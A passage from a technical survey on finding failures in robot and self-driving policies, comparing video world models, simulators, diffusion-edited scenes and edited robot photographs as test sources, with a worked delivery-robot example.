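| Simulator, second run | 0.942 | 6.1 | 0.094 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 15.9 | 0.655 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 18.4 | 0.721 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 17.1 | 0.633 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 21.1 | 0.783 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 23.6 | 0.751 | 0.045 |
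| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | −0.083 | 33.5 | 0.817 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 22.4 | 0.667 | −0.123 |

Only DW05 ranked the policies with any reliability, and its agreement with the simulator was far below the agreement between two simulator runs. None of the seven models was useful for telling which policies fail at which stage. A correlation over five policies is noisy, but the second simulator run reached 0.903 with the same five policies, so noise in the runs can't explain values near zero.

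Early cutoffs don't explain the failures either. Each generated run could last up to 1.2 times as long as its reference run. When the researchers gave more time to 3,500 of the failed runs that had reached this limit, only 17 succeeded.

### Why a good ranking can hide a wrong diagnosis

The success rate $S$ depends only on the total of the failures:

$$1 - S = \sum_{s} f(s),$$

where $f(s)$ is the share of runs that fail at stage $s$. Very different sets of failures can add up to the same total.

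A video world model can predict the correct success rates and ranking of policies while showing failures at the wrong stage. Suppose policy A really fails at the grasp in 30 percent of runs and at placing in 10 percent, while policy B fails at them in 15 and 5 percent. If the world model swaps each policy's grasp and placing failure rates, it still gives the correct success rates of 60 percent for A and 80 percent for B. But an engineer who relied on the generated video would collect new demonstrations of placing, when three quarters of the real failures happen at the grasp.

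Something close to this happened when a policy called FastWAM had to arrange three blocks by size. In the simulator, 66 percent of runs failed at grasping the small block and 16 percent at placing a block. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 percent. The total failure rates over all eight stages were fairly close, at 88 and 76 percent, but the stage error was 1.12. DreamDojo shifted the main failure from grasping to placing for all five policies. BWM did much better on FastWAM and matched the simulator's 66 percent at the small-block grasp, but its average in the table shows that this was an exception.

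If a world model turns missed grasps into successful ones, failures should shift toward later stages. Suppose 60 percent of real runs fail at the grasp and a quarter of the rest fail at placing, which is 10 percent of all runs. If only 6 percent of runs fail at the grasp in the world model and a quarter of the rest still fail at placing, placing failures rise to 23.5 percent of all runs. The world model is wrong only about the grasp, but the policy now appears to have a placing problem. WorldFailBench doesn't establish that this happened in DreamDojo.

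On the real humanoid, errors in how often each failure type occurred were smaller, from 9 to 24 points, but there was no second set of real runs to compare them with. The best world model also depended on the task, with A2World having the lowest errors for sweeping and GE-Sim 2.0 the lowest for collecting clothes. A company would therefore have to validate a world model on its own task, which requires examples of the real failures it hopes to avoid.

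### Small changes that make a robot fail

The third test is closest to what a failure search needs, which for the delivery robot is to find which change in the scene turns a safe crossing into a dangerous one. WorldFailBench looked for such changes by moving, rotating or resizing one object in small steps and running the policy ten times at each step. It kept 60 pairs of neighboring scenes in each simulator whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. It then measured the success rates again with ten new runs per scene to avoid keeping differences due to chance.

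In one RoboTwin task, a policy always succeeded with a bottle rotated by −60 degrees and always failed at −80 degrees. Four of the seven world models showed the policy doing better at −80 degrees, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of only 20 points.

Across all the RoboTwin pairs, the best world model for each kind of change identified the worse of the two scenes in only 68.5 percent of cases for position, 59.0 percent for orientation and 75.8 percent for size, while the second simulator run did so in 95 to 100 percent. The world models also made the changes too small in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2 percent).

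That last figure is slightly weaker evidence against the world models than it looks. The researchers chose pairs with large differences, and a world model can't overstate a drop from 100 to 0 percent. A model might also place the same failure one step away, between −40 and −60 degrees, and the test would count this as a missed change. But one step is 20 degrees or 4 centimeters, so a prediction that is off by one step wouldn't help a tester much. The errors in the size of the change were also very large, from 46 to 72 points on average.

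In LIBERO, the world models erred in the opposite direction, showing too many failures. When the task was to put two cans in a basket, the three policies actually failed to grasp the first can in 18 to 36 percent of runs, but in DreamDojo they failed in 98 to 100 percent. In another task, a policy's actual success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent when the researchers rotated a book from 40 to 50 degrees. In three world models, it was 0 percent at both angles. When almost every run in a world model fails, the model can't show which changes make a policy do worse. None of the six world models identified the worse scene in more than 17.5 percent of cases for any kind of change.

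So world models aren't always too optimistic. In both simulators, the generated outcome depends too little on the details that determine the real outcome.

### Why training favors success

Optimism is nevertheless the better-studied error, and the training data may explain it. People who collect robot data mostly record successful demonstrations and often discard the failures, so a world model's training data may include thousands of recordings of a gripper lifting a cup but few of one closing beside it.

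Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, show why such data can't teach the difference. Suppose that in the training data each starting situation $x$ comes with just one action, $a = \pi(x)$. Take any predictor $f(x, a)$ of whether the task will succeed, and define a second one that ignores the action:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

On every training example, $h$ gives the same answer as $f$, so the two have the same training error. Training therefore doesn't penalize a network for predicting the outcome from the scene alone. This doesn't prove that a trained network will ignore the action, because it may learn the effects of actions from similar scenes.

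Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, measured how often world models do this. They took successful actions and altered them in six ways that should cause a failure, such as gripping too weakly, releasing too early or overshooting the object. With $Y = 1$ for a video that shows success, the optimism bias is

$$\text{OB} = \Pr\big(Y(\hat{v}) = 1 \mid \text{the action really leads to failure}\big).$$

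They report $1 - \text{OB}$ as failure preservation, which is 100 percent for a world model that shows every failure as a failure.

Among the six models that take motor commands, failure preservation ranged from 12.8 percent to 48.7 percent, with the smaller version of DreamDojo the highest. Further training on demonstrations from one humanoid robot raised that model's completion rate on normal tasks from 14 to 92 percent but cut its failure preservation to 23.1 percent. The larger version of DreamDojo, with seven times as many parameters, had a failure preservation of 12.8 percent before and after this training. Neither extra training nor a larger model fixed the bias, and sometimes the bias was worse with them.

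Models that take text instead of motor commands did better, scoring 30.8 to 87.2 percent. But their prompts described the failure in words, which is a much stronger hint than a slightly weaker grip in a list of motor commands. A robot policy outputs motor commands, so the lower scores of the models that take them matter more for testing a policy. A high score can also mislead. Wan 2.1 scored 87.2 percent, but in a pilot study its videos were so poor and implausible that, as Yang and colleagues point out, it had limited ability to show a recognizable success.

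One weakness of MiraBench is its assumption, from basic physics, that the altered actions would fail. Xu and colleagues tested the same kinds of alteration at various strengths in the LIBERO simulator, and 1,196 of the 1,680 altered runs still succeeded. The share of successes could be much lower for MiraBench's alterations, because Xu and colleagues included mild ones. Still, some of the successes that MiraBench counted as false may have been correct.

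### Repairs and their side effects

If each scene comes with only one action, the natural fix is to add others. Xu and colleagues did this with their method, CureWM. They altered successful demonstrations to varying degrees, ran each altered version in a simulator or on a real robot arm, and recorded what happened. They then continued training the world model on both the failures and the altered runs that still succeeded.

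The main simulator test used Cosmos Policy, a network that outputs robot commands, future images and a value between 0 and 1 that predicts how well the task will go. After ordinary further training, the network gave a value above 0.5 to 79.6 percent of verified failures. CureWM reduced this to 30.2 percent in the best of four training runs and to 37.9 percent on average.

A network could give failures lower values simply by giving every run a lower value. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often a random success gets a higher value than a random failure, where guessing would score 0.5. This rose from 0.495 to 0.743, so the network got better at telling successes from failures. But it also gave more false alarms, as the share of successful runs given a value of 0.5 or lower rose from 31 to 38 percent.

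Another set of LIBERO tasks shows why both measures are necessary. There the network told successes from failures no better than guessing, before or after the repair. Measuring optimism alone would have missed this, because the network gave a high value to only 2.5 percent of failures. It also gave a low value to more than 99 percent of successes.

The results on a real arm that picked up and placed a cup were encouraging. The researchers repaired Ctrl-World, a model that generates video, and counted how often its video for a failing command sequence was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This happened in 27 of 30 cases when the model had trained only on successes and in 10 of 30 after the repair. In the first half of the test, three people who didn't know which model had made the videos judged eight of 15 predictions to be successes before the repair and none of 15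 after it. But the researchers found no clear benefit when they repaired the model with the cup and then tested it on picking up a cube.

The kind of failure in the training data also matters. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 altered demonstrations that failed with training on 140 failures from a policy's own runs. After equal training, the average difference in value between successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. Repeating the failures already in the official training data hardly helped either. A company that has saved its robots' failures may therefore get less from them than it expects, unless it also records what a slightly different action would have done in the same scene.

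The repair can also make a robot worse at its tasks. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, Cosmos Policy opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts before the repair and in 17 of 30 after a short repair that used only grasping failures. Longer training raised this to 26 but also halved the difference in value between normal and altered actions. The drop in performance occurs because Cosmos Policy both predicts outcomes and controls the robot, so using separate networks for the world model and the policy would avoid it.

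*DreamTrue* never runs the altered actions. It shifts the end point of a recorded arm movement, has the world model generate video of the new movement, and scores the video with a second network. The researchers trained that network on human annotations of 44,900 videos, which marked visible errors such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. They then trained the world model further, rewarding it for videos with fewer such errors. In 160 test cases with altered actions, the share of videos with an interaction error fell from 48.12 to 6.25 percent.

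That is a large improvement over the same model without the extra training, though another model, GE-Sim 2.0, had already reached 7.5 percent, a difference of only two videos. The training removes impossible events, but it can't by itself teach the world model when a possible event would happen. A clean grasp and a near miss can both look physically sensible, and without a real run nobody knows which of them the command would have produced.

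### Searching the noise for failures

All the tests so far used ordinary random noise in the world model. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) instead searches the noise for a future in which the robot fails. This is the most direct form of failure search through a generator, using video instead of single images.

The tester fixes the opening frames $o$ and the robot's commands $a$, and describes the failure in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". The noise $\epsilon$ then determines the video completely. A vision-language model answers whether the video matches the description, and the search maximizes

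$$\log p(\text{yes} \mid W(\epsilon, o, a)) - \log p(\text{no} \mid W(\epsilon, o, a)) + C(\epsilon),$$

where $C$ penalizes noise that no longer looks like a random Gaussian sample.

The noise consists of 57,600 numbers for Ctrl-World and 921,600 for Vista, a world model for driving. As with single images, a search without the penalty $C$ leaves the typical set and the video becomes incoherent. The penalty has terms for length and repeating patterns, like those described earlier for images, and a term that keeps the numbers uncorrelated. Computing the gradient through all 50 steps of the diffusion model would take too much memory, so the program uses the gradient at the finished video as an approximation. The program takes 10 search steps for the robot arm and 20 for driving.

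Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream in a small simulation where they could determine which failures were possible. A toy car drives at constant speed, and its steering reverses at random in one step out of five. For each of 5,000 starting positions and command sequences, they simulated 10,000 possible drives to check whether the car could enter a forbidden circle. StressDream found most of the cases in which it could, and raised few false alarms. Without the penalty, it also reported failures that could never happen.

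This is good evidence that the penalty works, and it is a check against something other than the world model. However, this version doesn't test the vision-language model or the gradient approximation, which the full-size search depends on. It instead used exact gradients and a small network trained to estimate from the image how far the car is from the circle.

The robot-arm test used six tasks, such as putting a knife in a light bowl or moving an open bag of coffee beans. For 100 command sequences that had failed on the real robot, unsteered generation showed a failure in 54 percent and StressDream in 94 percent. But a method that made every video end in failure would score 100 percent, so judging the result also requires knowing how often StressDream shows failures for commands that succeeded on the real robot.

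StressDream showed failures for some of these too. Seo and colleagues argue that these failures aren't necessarily false alarms, because the robot may have been lucky, and that many of the flagged movements did look risky. That is reasonable for an open bag lifted at an angle, but one recorded run can't settle it. The tester would have to repeat the flagged movement perhaps 50 times and count the spills.

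The strongest outside evidence is indirect. Seo and colleagues trained a policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task and gave a tenth of the usual weight to those for which StressDream had found a failure. On the real robot, this policy succeeded in 71 percent of runs, while one trained with equal weights succeeded in 39 percent. With 20 runs on each of six tasks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The flagged demonstrations were probably worse to learn from, but a comparison with demonstrations that people had picked as risky would show how much the search itself added.

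StressDream also makes failures easier to describe than a search over a GAN's latent space does, because the tester names the outcome beforehand. But the description covers only what went wrong. To fix the policy, an engineer also needs to know whether the beans spilled because of the angle of the bag, the speed of the arm or the amount of coffee.

The commands also stay fixed during the search, so the method shows how the robot's surroundings might make a planned movement go wrong, but not how a policy would react as that happens. For the delivery robot, it could look for a pedestrian who steps out in front of the robot when it is already crossing, but it couldn't show whether the controller would brake.

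Finally, the search can find only failures that the world model has learned to generate. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Ctrl-World on 100 to 250 recordings per task, including failures, before searching it. For driving, they compared the original Vista, which wasn't trained on collisions, with a version that was. The original produced no convincing collisions, even when the search pushed it toward them. In one case, the other car disappeared just before the crash.

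## Which source of test images suits an embodied system?

Instead of searching a generator's latent space, the delivery robot's maker can build the crossing in a simulator with named settings. It can also use a hybrid, in which a simulator fixes the scene and a generator changes how it looks, or edit photographs from its robots' own cameras.

The table compares these options with the ones discussed so far. The second-to-last column shows whether conditions appear in the test about as often as they do when the system is in use.

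| Source | Can the tester name and set the conditions? | Is the correct action known? | Do the images look real? | Do the frequencies match use? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with named parameters | Yes, if someone modeled them | Yes | Often recognizably artificial | Only if the tester sets them from field data | Months of building, then very cheap runs |
| Simulator plus generator | Yes | Yes, if the generator keeps the scene intact | Better, depending on the method | As for a simulator | A simulator, network training and image checks |
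| Edited photographs from the robot | Yes, in words | Often, if the edit leaves the relevant objects alone | Mostly | The photographs do, the edits don't | Low, plus image checks |
| Text-to-image generator | Yes, but other things change too | Only after a check | Mostly | No | Low, plus image checks |
| Free latent search | No | Only after a check | Often not | No | Many hours of human review |
| Video world model | Partly, through the opening frame and text | Someone must judge the video | Mostly | Only the opening frames | Many hours of robot video and a large model |
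| Real trials | Only what staff can arrange or wait for | Yes | Yes | Yes, if sampled from ordinary operation | High, and failures can hurt people |

### Naming the conditions in a simulator

In a simulator, the tester decides beforehand what each parameter means, so the parameter values that cause a failure also describe it. If the search covers enough cases, it can also produce a general rule about when the system fails.

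In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere. Eight parameters described each attempt, including the object's mass, size, shape and friction, the error in the arm's joint positions, and the number of obstacles. Kim first spread 10,000 attempts evenly over the parameter ranges, and the arm succeeded in 33.3 percent of them. Kim then ran another 10,000 attempts in the ranges where the success rate had been between 30 and 70 percent, because the border between success and failure runs through them.

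Kim then fitted a formula to the results, with friction $\mu$ and mass $m$ in kilograms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = -1.469 + 3.691\,\mu - 0.419\,m - 1.400\,\mu m.$$

Success and failure are equally likely where the right side is zero, which happens at a friction of

$$\mu^{*}(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

An object of 0.1 kg needs a friction of 0.43 for an even chance of success, and an object of 1 kg needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula.) Above about 1.4 kg, the required friction is higher than any Kim tested. An engineer can use this rule to decide, for example, whether to fit rubber pads to the gripper or set a weight limit. A search through images would not have found the rule, because images don't show friction.

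Kim also offers a shorter version, which limits the arm to objects with friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. This version ignores the interaction between friction and mass. An object with a friction of 0.6 and a mass of 0.9 kg passes both limits, but the arm has only a 40 percent chance of success with it according to the full formula. Even the full formula's cutoff is the point where the arm fails half the time. Kim requires a 92 percent success rate for release, which the formula predicts for a 0.1 kg object only once friction reaches 1.11.

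The first 30,000 attempts, including 10,000 with a second type of arm, took less than 14 hours on one graphics card. But the rule describes a scripted controller, not a learned one. On a separate set of 68 scenarios, the scripted controller succeeded every time and seven learned policies failed every time. One of these policies, GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65 percent of attempts on LIBERO, which runs in a different simulator. The objects, cameras and layouts changed along with the simulator, so this result doesn't show which change made the policy fail. Because the learned policies failed in every scenario, the results also don't show which conditions affect their success.

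For conditions visible to a camera, *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator with more than 8,000 objects and tests object detectors in it. Each video clip follows one object while one setting changes: how far a door or drawer is open, how bright the room is, how much of the object is in view, the zoom, or the camera's tilt. The simulator supplies the object's position, so nobody has to label anything.

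The detectors got steeply worse once less than half of the object was visible. They also did badly in dim light, but increasing brightness beyond the middle of the scale made little difference. Open microwaves and cabinets were harder to detect than closed ones. If the delivery robot's network showed the same weakness for half-hidden objects, its maker could turn that directly into a rule, such as making the robot wait whenever a bus covers half the signal.

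Ge and colleagues checked these trends with 430 photographs of real objects, taken at five levels of each condition to match the simulated clips. The real and simulated curves had similar shapes. Each level had only about 17 photographs, and the zoom test covered less than a third of the simulated range, so this is decent evidence for the direction of each effect but not for an exact threshold.

Simulators are limited to what somebody has modeled. If nobody has modeled a lit advertisement, no search can put one behind the signal. This limit is slightly less restrictive than it sounds, because a detailed simulator contains many things that nobody chose as test conditions. For example, the painted marking that led the simulated aircraft off the runway was part of the scenery, and the search found it without a parameter for markings.

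### Do simulated results carry over to real robots?

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between what a tester gets from a simulation and from its real counterpart. Because of this gap, an individual test that fails in simulation may pass on the street, or the reverse.

The evidence that simulators reproduce average real-world performance is encouraging. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated results for 22 combinations of robot and task. They trained policies on recordings of real robots, then ran each policy on the real robot and in the simulator with the objects laid out the same way. They scored each trial from 0 to 1 based on the stages completed, so the scores aren't success rates. Real and simulated scores differed by 0.04 on average and by 0.11 at most, with a correlation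 of 0.97.

With 30 to 100 trials on each side, a closer match would be hard to detect. If each trial were a simple pass or fail, chance alone would produce average differences of roughly 0.05 to 0.10. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the tasks varied so much in difficulty, with real scores ranging from 0.24 for stacking blocks to 1.00 for sorting fruit. A simulator that got only the difficulty of each task roughly right would have a high correlation, even if it were wrong about which conditions within a task make the robot fail.

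These were also prepared layouts, not ones found by a search. A search for failures favors conditions where the simulator predicts failure, including those where it is wrong. Agreement is therefore probably worse on failures found by search than on average scores.

Contact between objects is a likely source of such errors. The Genie Sim researchers adjusted the settings for a sponge in one physics engine to match a recording of a real grasp, then copied those settings to another engine. In the second engine, those settings raised the position error from 26 to 525 millimeters, and the gripper failed to lift the sponge. A pen and a shuttlecock rolled away before the gripper closed. All three tasks worked after the researchers changed the second engine's contact and damping settings. A friction limit like Kim's may therefore hold only in the engine that produced it, and Kim hasn't yet compared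 it with a real arm.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares simulation, mixed reality and real driving, using a small vehicle and its digital copy. It identifies conditions under which failures in one kind of test don't transfer to another. A company should therefore treat a simulated failure as a prediction and try to reproduce it on the robot.

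### Changing the look of a simulated scene

Simulators usually offer only a few kinds of weather and scenery, and adding more takes a lot of work. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion models to add them. The simulator still computes the car's motion, so the test runs in closed loop with ordinary physics, but the driving system sees the same road in a forest, in a dust storm or at night.

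The study compared three methods of editing simulator images. Instruction editing changes the whole frame according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road's pixels, which the simulator can locate exactly, and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a step that partly redraws the whole frame so that the road fits its new surroundings.

The right steering depends on the shape of the road, so the researchers built a validator that compares this shape before and after the change. A segmentation network marks the road's pixels in both frames. The validator rejects the new frame if the similarity between the two road shapes is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

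People compared 108 pairs of frames and reached a clear majority view on 87. The validator had accepted 51 of these, and people considered three of the 51 invalid. The published error of 3 percent is three out of all 87 pairs. The error among accepted images is 6 percent, which matters more to a tester because only accepted images reach the driving system. The validator also rejected 16 images that people considered valid, but this wastes only computing time. It did much better than the reconstruction-based validators described earlier, probably because it checks only the one thing that determines the right steering.

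Diffusion models took about one to two seconds per frame, and consecutive frames could look quite different. The researchers therefore trained faster networks to imitate the diffusion models, one for each method and condition. These networks needed 12 milliseconds per frame and lengthened each test by only 2 percent. However, the people in the study had judged the diffusion models' images, not those of the faster networks.

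In 108 simulations, four lane-keeping systems left the lane or hit something 600 times. Under the simulator's own conditions, they did so 31 times.

| Source of the images | Accepted by the validator | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 52% | 411 |
| Inpainting | over 99% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | about 88% | 92 |
| Simulator's own conditions | not applicable | 31 |

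The headline result of 20 times as many failures depends heavily on instruction editing, which produced more than two thirds of them. People rated its images the least realistic, and Baresi and colleagues suggest this may be partly why the driving systems failed on them. The method with the most realistic images found 92 failures, about three times as many as the simulator's own conditions, but this comparison also uses total failures rather than failures per run.

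The study did not reproduce any of the 600 failures on a real vehicle. Retraining the driving systems on the generated images reduced their errors under the simulator's own conditions by 35 percent on average. The systems evidently learned something useful from the images, but this test also took place in the simulator.

A smaller experiment comes closer to the delivery robot's problem. In CARLA, a detailed simulator of city traffic, a driving system ran no red lights in the original scenes but ran 25 after the generator changed the scenery. The researchers kept the signals' pixels during inpainting, and their validator compared the signals' shapes afterward. But comparing shapes wouldn't reveal a change from red to green, and the faster network redraws the whole frame, so it could change a signal's color. Before counting the 25 violations as genuine failures, a tester would have to check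 that each signal still looked red.

The generator also changes only what the camera sees. Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a real car would have less grip and might need to steer differently. Their method could show a snow-covered road, but the simulated car would drive as if the road were dry.

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, search the scene instead of its look. Their tool, DESIGNATE, moves and turns a car in a simulated city. For each position, the simulator produces a map that marks every pixel as road, car, building and so on. A GAN trained on photographs of European streets turns this map into a realistic picture. The system under test has to recover the map from the picture, so the tester already has the right answer. Its score for cars is

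$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the car pixels it found, $FP$ the pixels it wrongly marked as car, and $FN$ the car pixels it missed. The search looks for pictures with low scores that also differ from those it has already found. Retraining on them raised the system's accuracy by eight percentage points.

The map gives the right answer only if the GAN draws what the map specifies. If the GAN leaves out a distant car, the system loses points for not finding it. Attaoui and colleagues therefore added a score to screen out irrelevant images, such as those that don't match their maps.

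Each DESIGNATE failure comes with a place and a viewing direction, but somebody still has to work out what several failures have in common. A follow-up, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), lists two uses for the saved images, inspection and automatic retraining.

### Editing the robot's own photographs

A company without a good simulator can start from frames its robots have recorded. The camera, street and signal are already right in these frames, and a text instruction changes one thing in them.

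In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a robot arm that grasps objects on a table. They chose twelve changes: three colors of light, three colors of table, four distracting objects, a person nearby and a different table height. For most of these, the image editor Imagen 3 made four versions of each frame, and a vision-language model picked the best or rejected all four.

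The arm never acts on the edited frames. Instead, the method measures how far each edited frame lies from ordinary frames in the policy's internal representation, and flags it as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate under a change $f$ is then

$$\hat{R}_f = 1 - \alpha_f,$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited frames that the method flags. The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gives the right success rate, about 65 percent, under ordinary conditions. The tester doesn't need to know the correct action for an edited frame, which avoids the oracle problem.

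The researchers then made each change for real and ran two policies at least 20 times under each, for more than 500 trials. Changing the table height cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 percent, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that the table height would matter far more than the person. Across all twelve changes, its predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other, and their rank correlations with the real rates were 0.8 and 0.7.

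Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is plausible for the first policy but seems too generous for the second, because chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.10 at most. The editing may not be to blame, since an unfamiliar frame doesn't always lead to a failed grasp, and the errors were 0.20 and 0.21 with real photographs of the changed conditions, though the researchers had far fewer of those.

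The method was accurate enough to guide data collection. The researchers recorded about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to hurt the policy most. After further training, the policy's success rate under those changes was two to seven times higher. It also rose under other light and table colors, so some of the gain may have come simply from more varied data. A comparison with an equal amount of data from randomly chosen conditions would have shown how much the predictions helped.

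Editing the lighting in an image doesn't move the shadows as a real change in lighting would, and an object added to two camera views can have a different shape in each. For the most important change, the table height, the editor only recolored the table and the researchers then zoomed in on it, so the result didn't depend on whether the generator could render geometry correctly. The method also can't detect the effect of a change that doesn't show in an image, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

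### When free latent search is still useful

Simulators and edited photographs rely on somebody to think of the conditions to test. The best reason to keep using latent search is that it can suggest a condition nobody has listed, though the tester then has to describe that condition in words and reproduce it by other means.

Suppose a search for the delivery robot returns 200 frames on which the controller outputs "go". Reviewers discard the broken pictures and those in which the signal is no longer red, leaving 40. In 12 of the 40, wet pavement reflects a green light meant for cars. The tester hypothesizes that the controller mistakes the reflection for the pedestrian signal.

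The 12 frames can't also serve as evidence for the hypothesis, because the tester chose it to fit them. The next step is to build the crossing in a simulator and run it with and without the reflection, keeping everything else the same. If the reflection raises the failure rate, staff can pour water on the ground at a real test crossing and repeat the test there. If the failure rate doesn't rise and the simulator renders reflections well, the tester should drop the hypothesis.

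Rupprecht and colleagues used their generated game frames this way, and Wiles and colleagues similarly went from generated images of flies to photographs of real ones. The generated images only had to give people an idea, so a few distorted buildings in the background did no harm.

Whether latent search is worth the reviewers' time depends on what other data the company has. Records of near misses and emergency stops also suggest conditions that nobody listed, and they contain no artifacts from image generation. After the Tallinn incident, Starship could explain the misread signal without any search. Latent search is more useful before release, when a company has plenty of ordinary footage but few failures.

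### Choosing for the delivery robot

If the company wants to find any failure that shows the controller isn't ready, edited photographs are a good place to start. It could take 500 night frames in which the signal is red and have an editor add a lit advertisement behind the signal, while keeping the signal's pixels unchanged. It should use night frames because a signal copied from a daytime photograph would still look as it does in daylight. Reviewers then check the frames on which the controller outputs "go", and staff recreate the most convincing cases at a test crossing with a real signal and a real lit panel. If the robot starts to cross on red there, the controller isn't ready.

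Single frames can't show failures that develop over time, such as those that occur when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, so a simulator is the better choice for finding them. A video world model could produce more realistic images, but the ones tested so far often get the conditions for failure wrong.

To describe a failure, the company needs to vary the suspected causes separately. Suppose it simulates 200 red-light crossings for each combination of time (day or night) and background (with or without a lit panel behind the signal). The numbers in the table are invented.

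| Condition | Failures in 200 simulated crossings | Share of the city's crossings | Contribution to the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no panel | 0 | 74% | 0 |
| Day, lit panel | 1 | 1% | 0.005 points |
| Night, no panel | 1 | 24.5% | 0.12 points |
| Night, lit panel | 44 | 0.5% | 0.11 points |

The second column gives a clear description of the failures. The controller fails at 22 percent of crossings at night with a lit panel, but hardly ever when only one of these conditions is present. An engineer can collect training images for this combination, and the company can route its robots around such crossings at night until the controller improves. A few dozen approaches at a real crossing, with the panel switched on and off, would show whether the description holds outside the simulator.

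The same test is poorly suited to counting failures. Adding up the last column gives an overall failure rate of 0.24 percent, but half of that comes from a single failure at night without a panel. The daytime crossings are a bigger problem because, with no failures in 200 runs, their true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. They make up 74 percent of all crossings, so they could add 1.1 percentage points to the overall rate, ten times as much as the failure the company has just described.

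To count failures, the company should therefore do most of its runs in the conditions where most crossings happen. About 22,000 daytime runs without a failure would bring that 1.1 points down to 0.01. A simulator can do this cheaply, but the result is still a failure rate in the simulator. The company also needs real crossings, each with a simulated copy, to correct for the difference between simulated and real failure rates, as described earlier. It should draw them at random from the robots' ordinary routes, because crossings that staff picked for looking dangerous would make the estimated failure rate too high.
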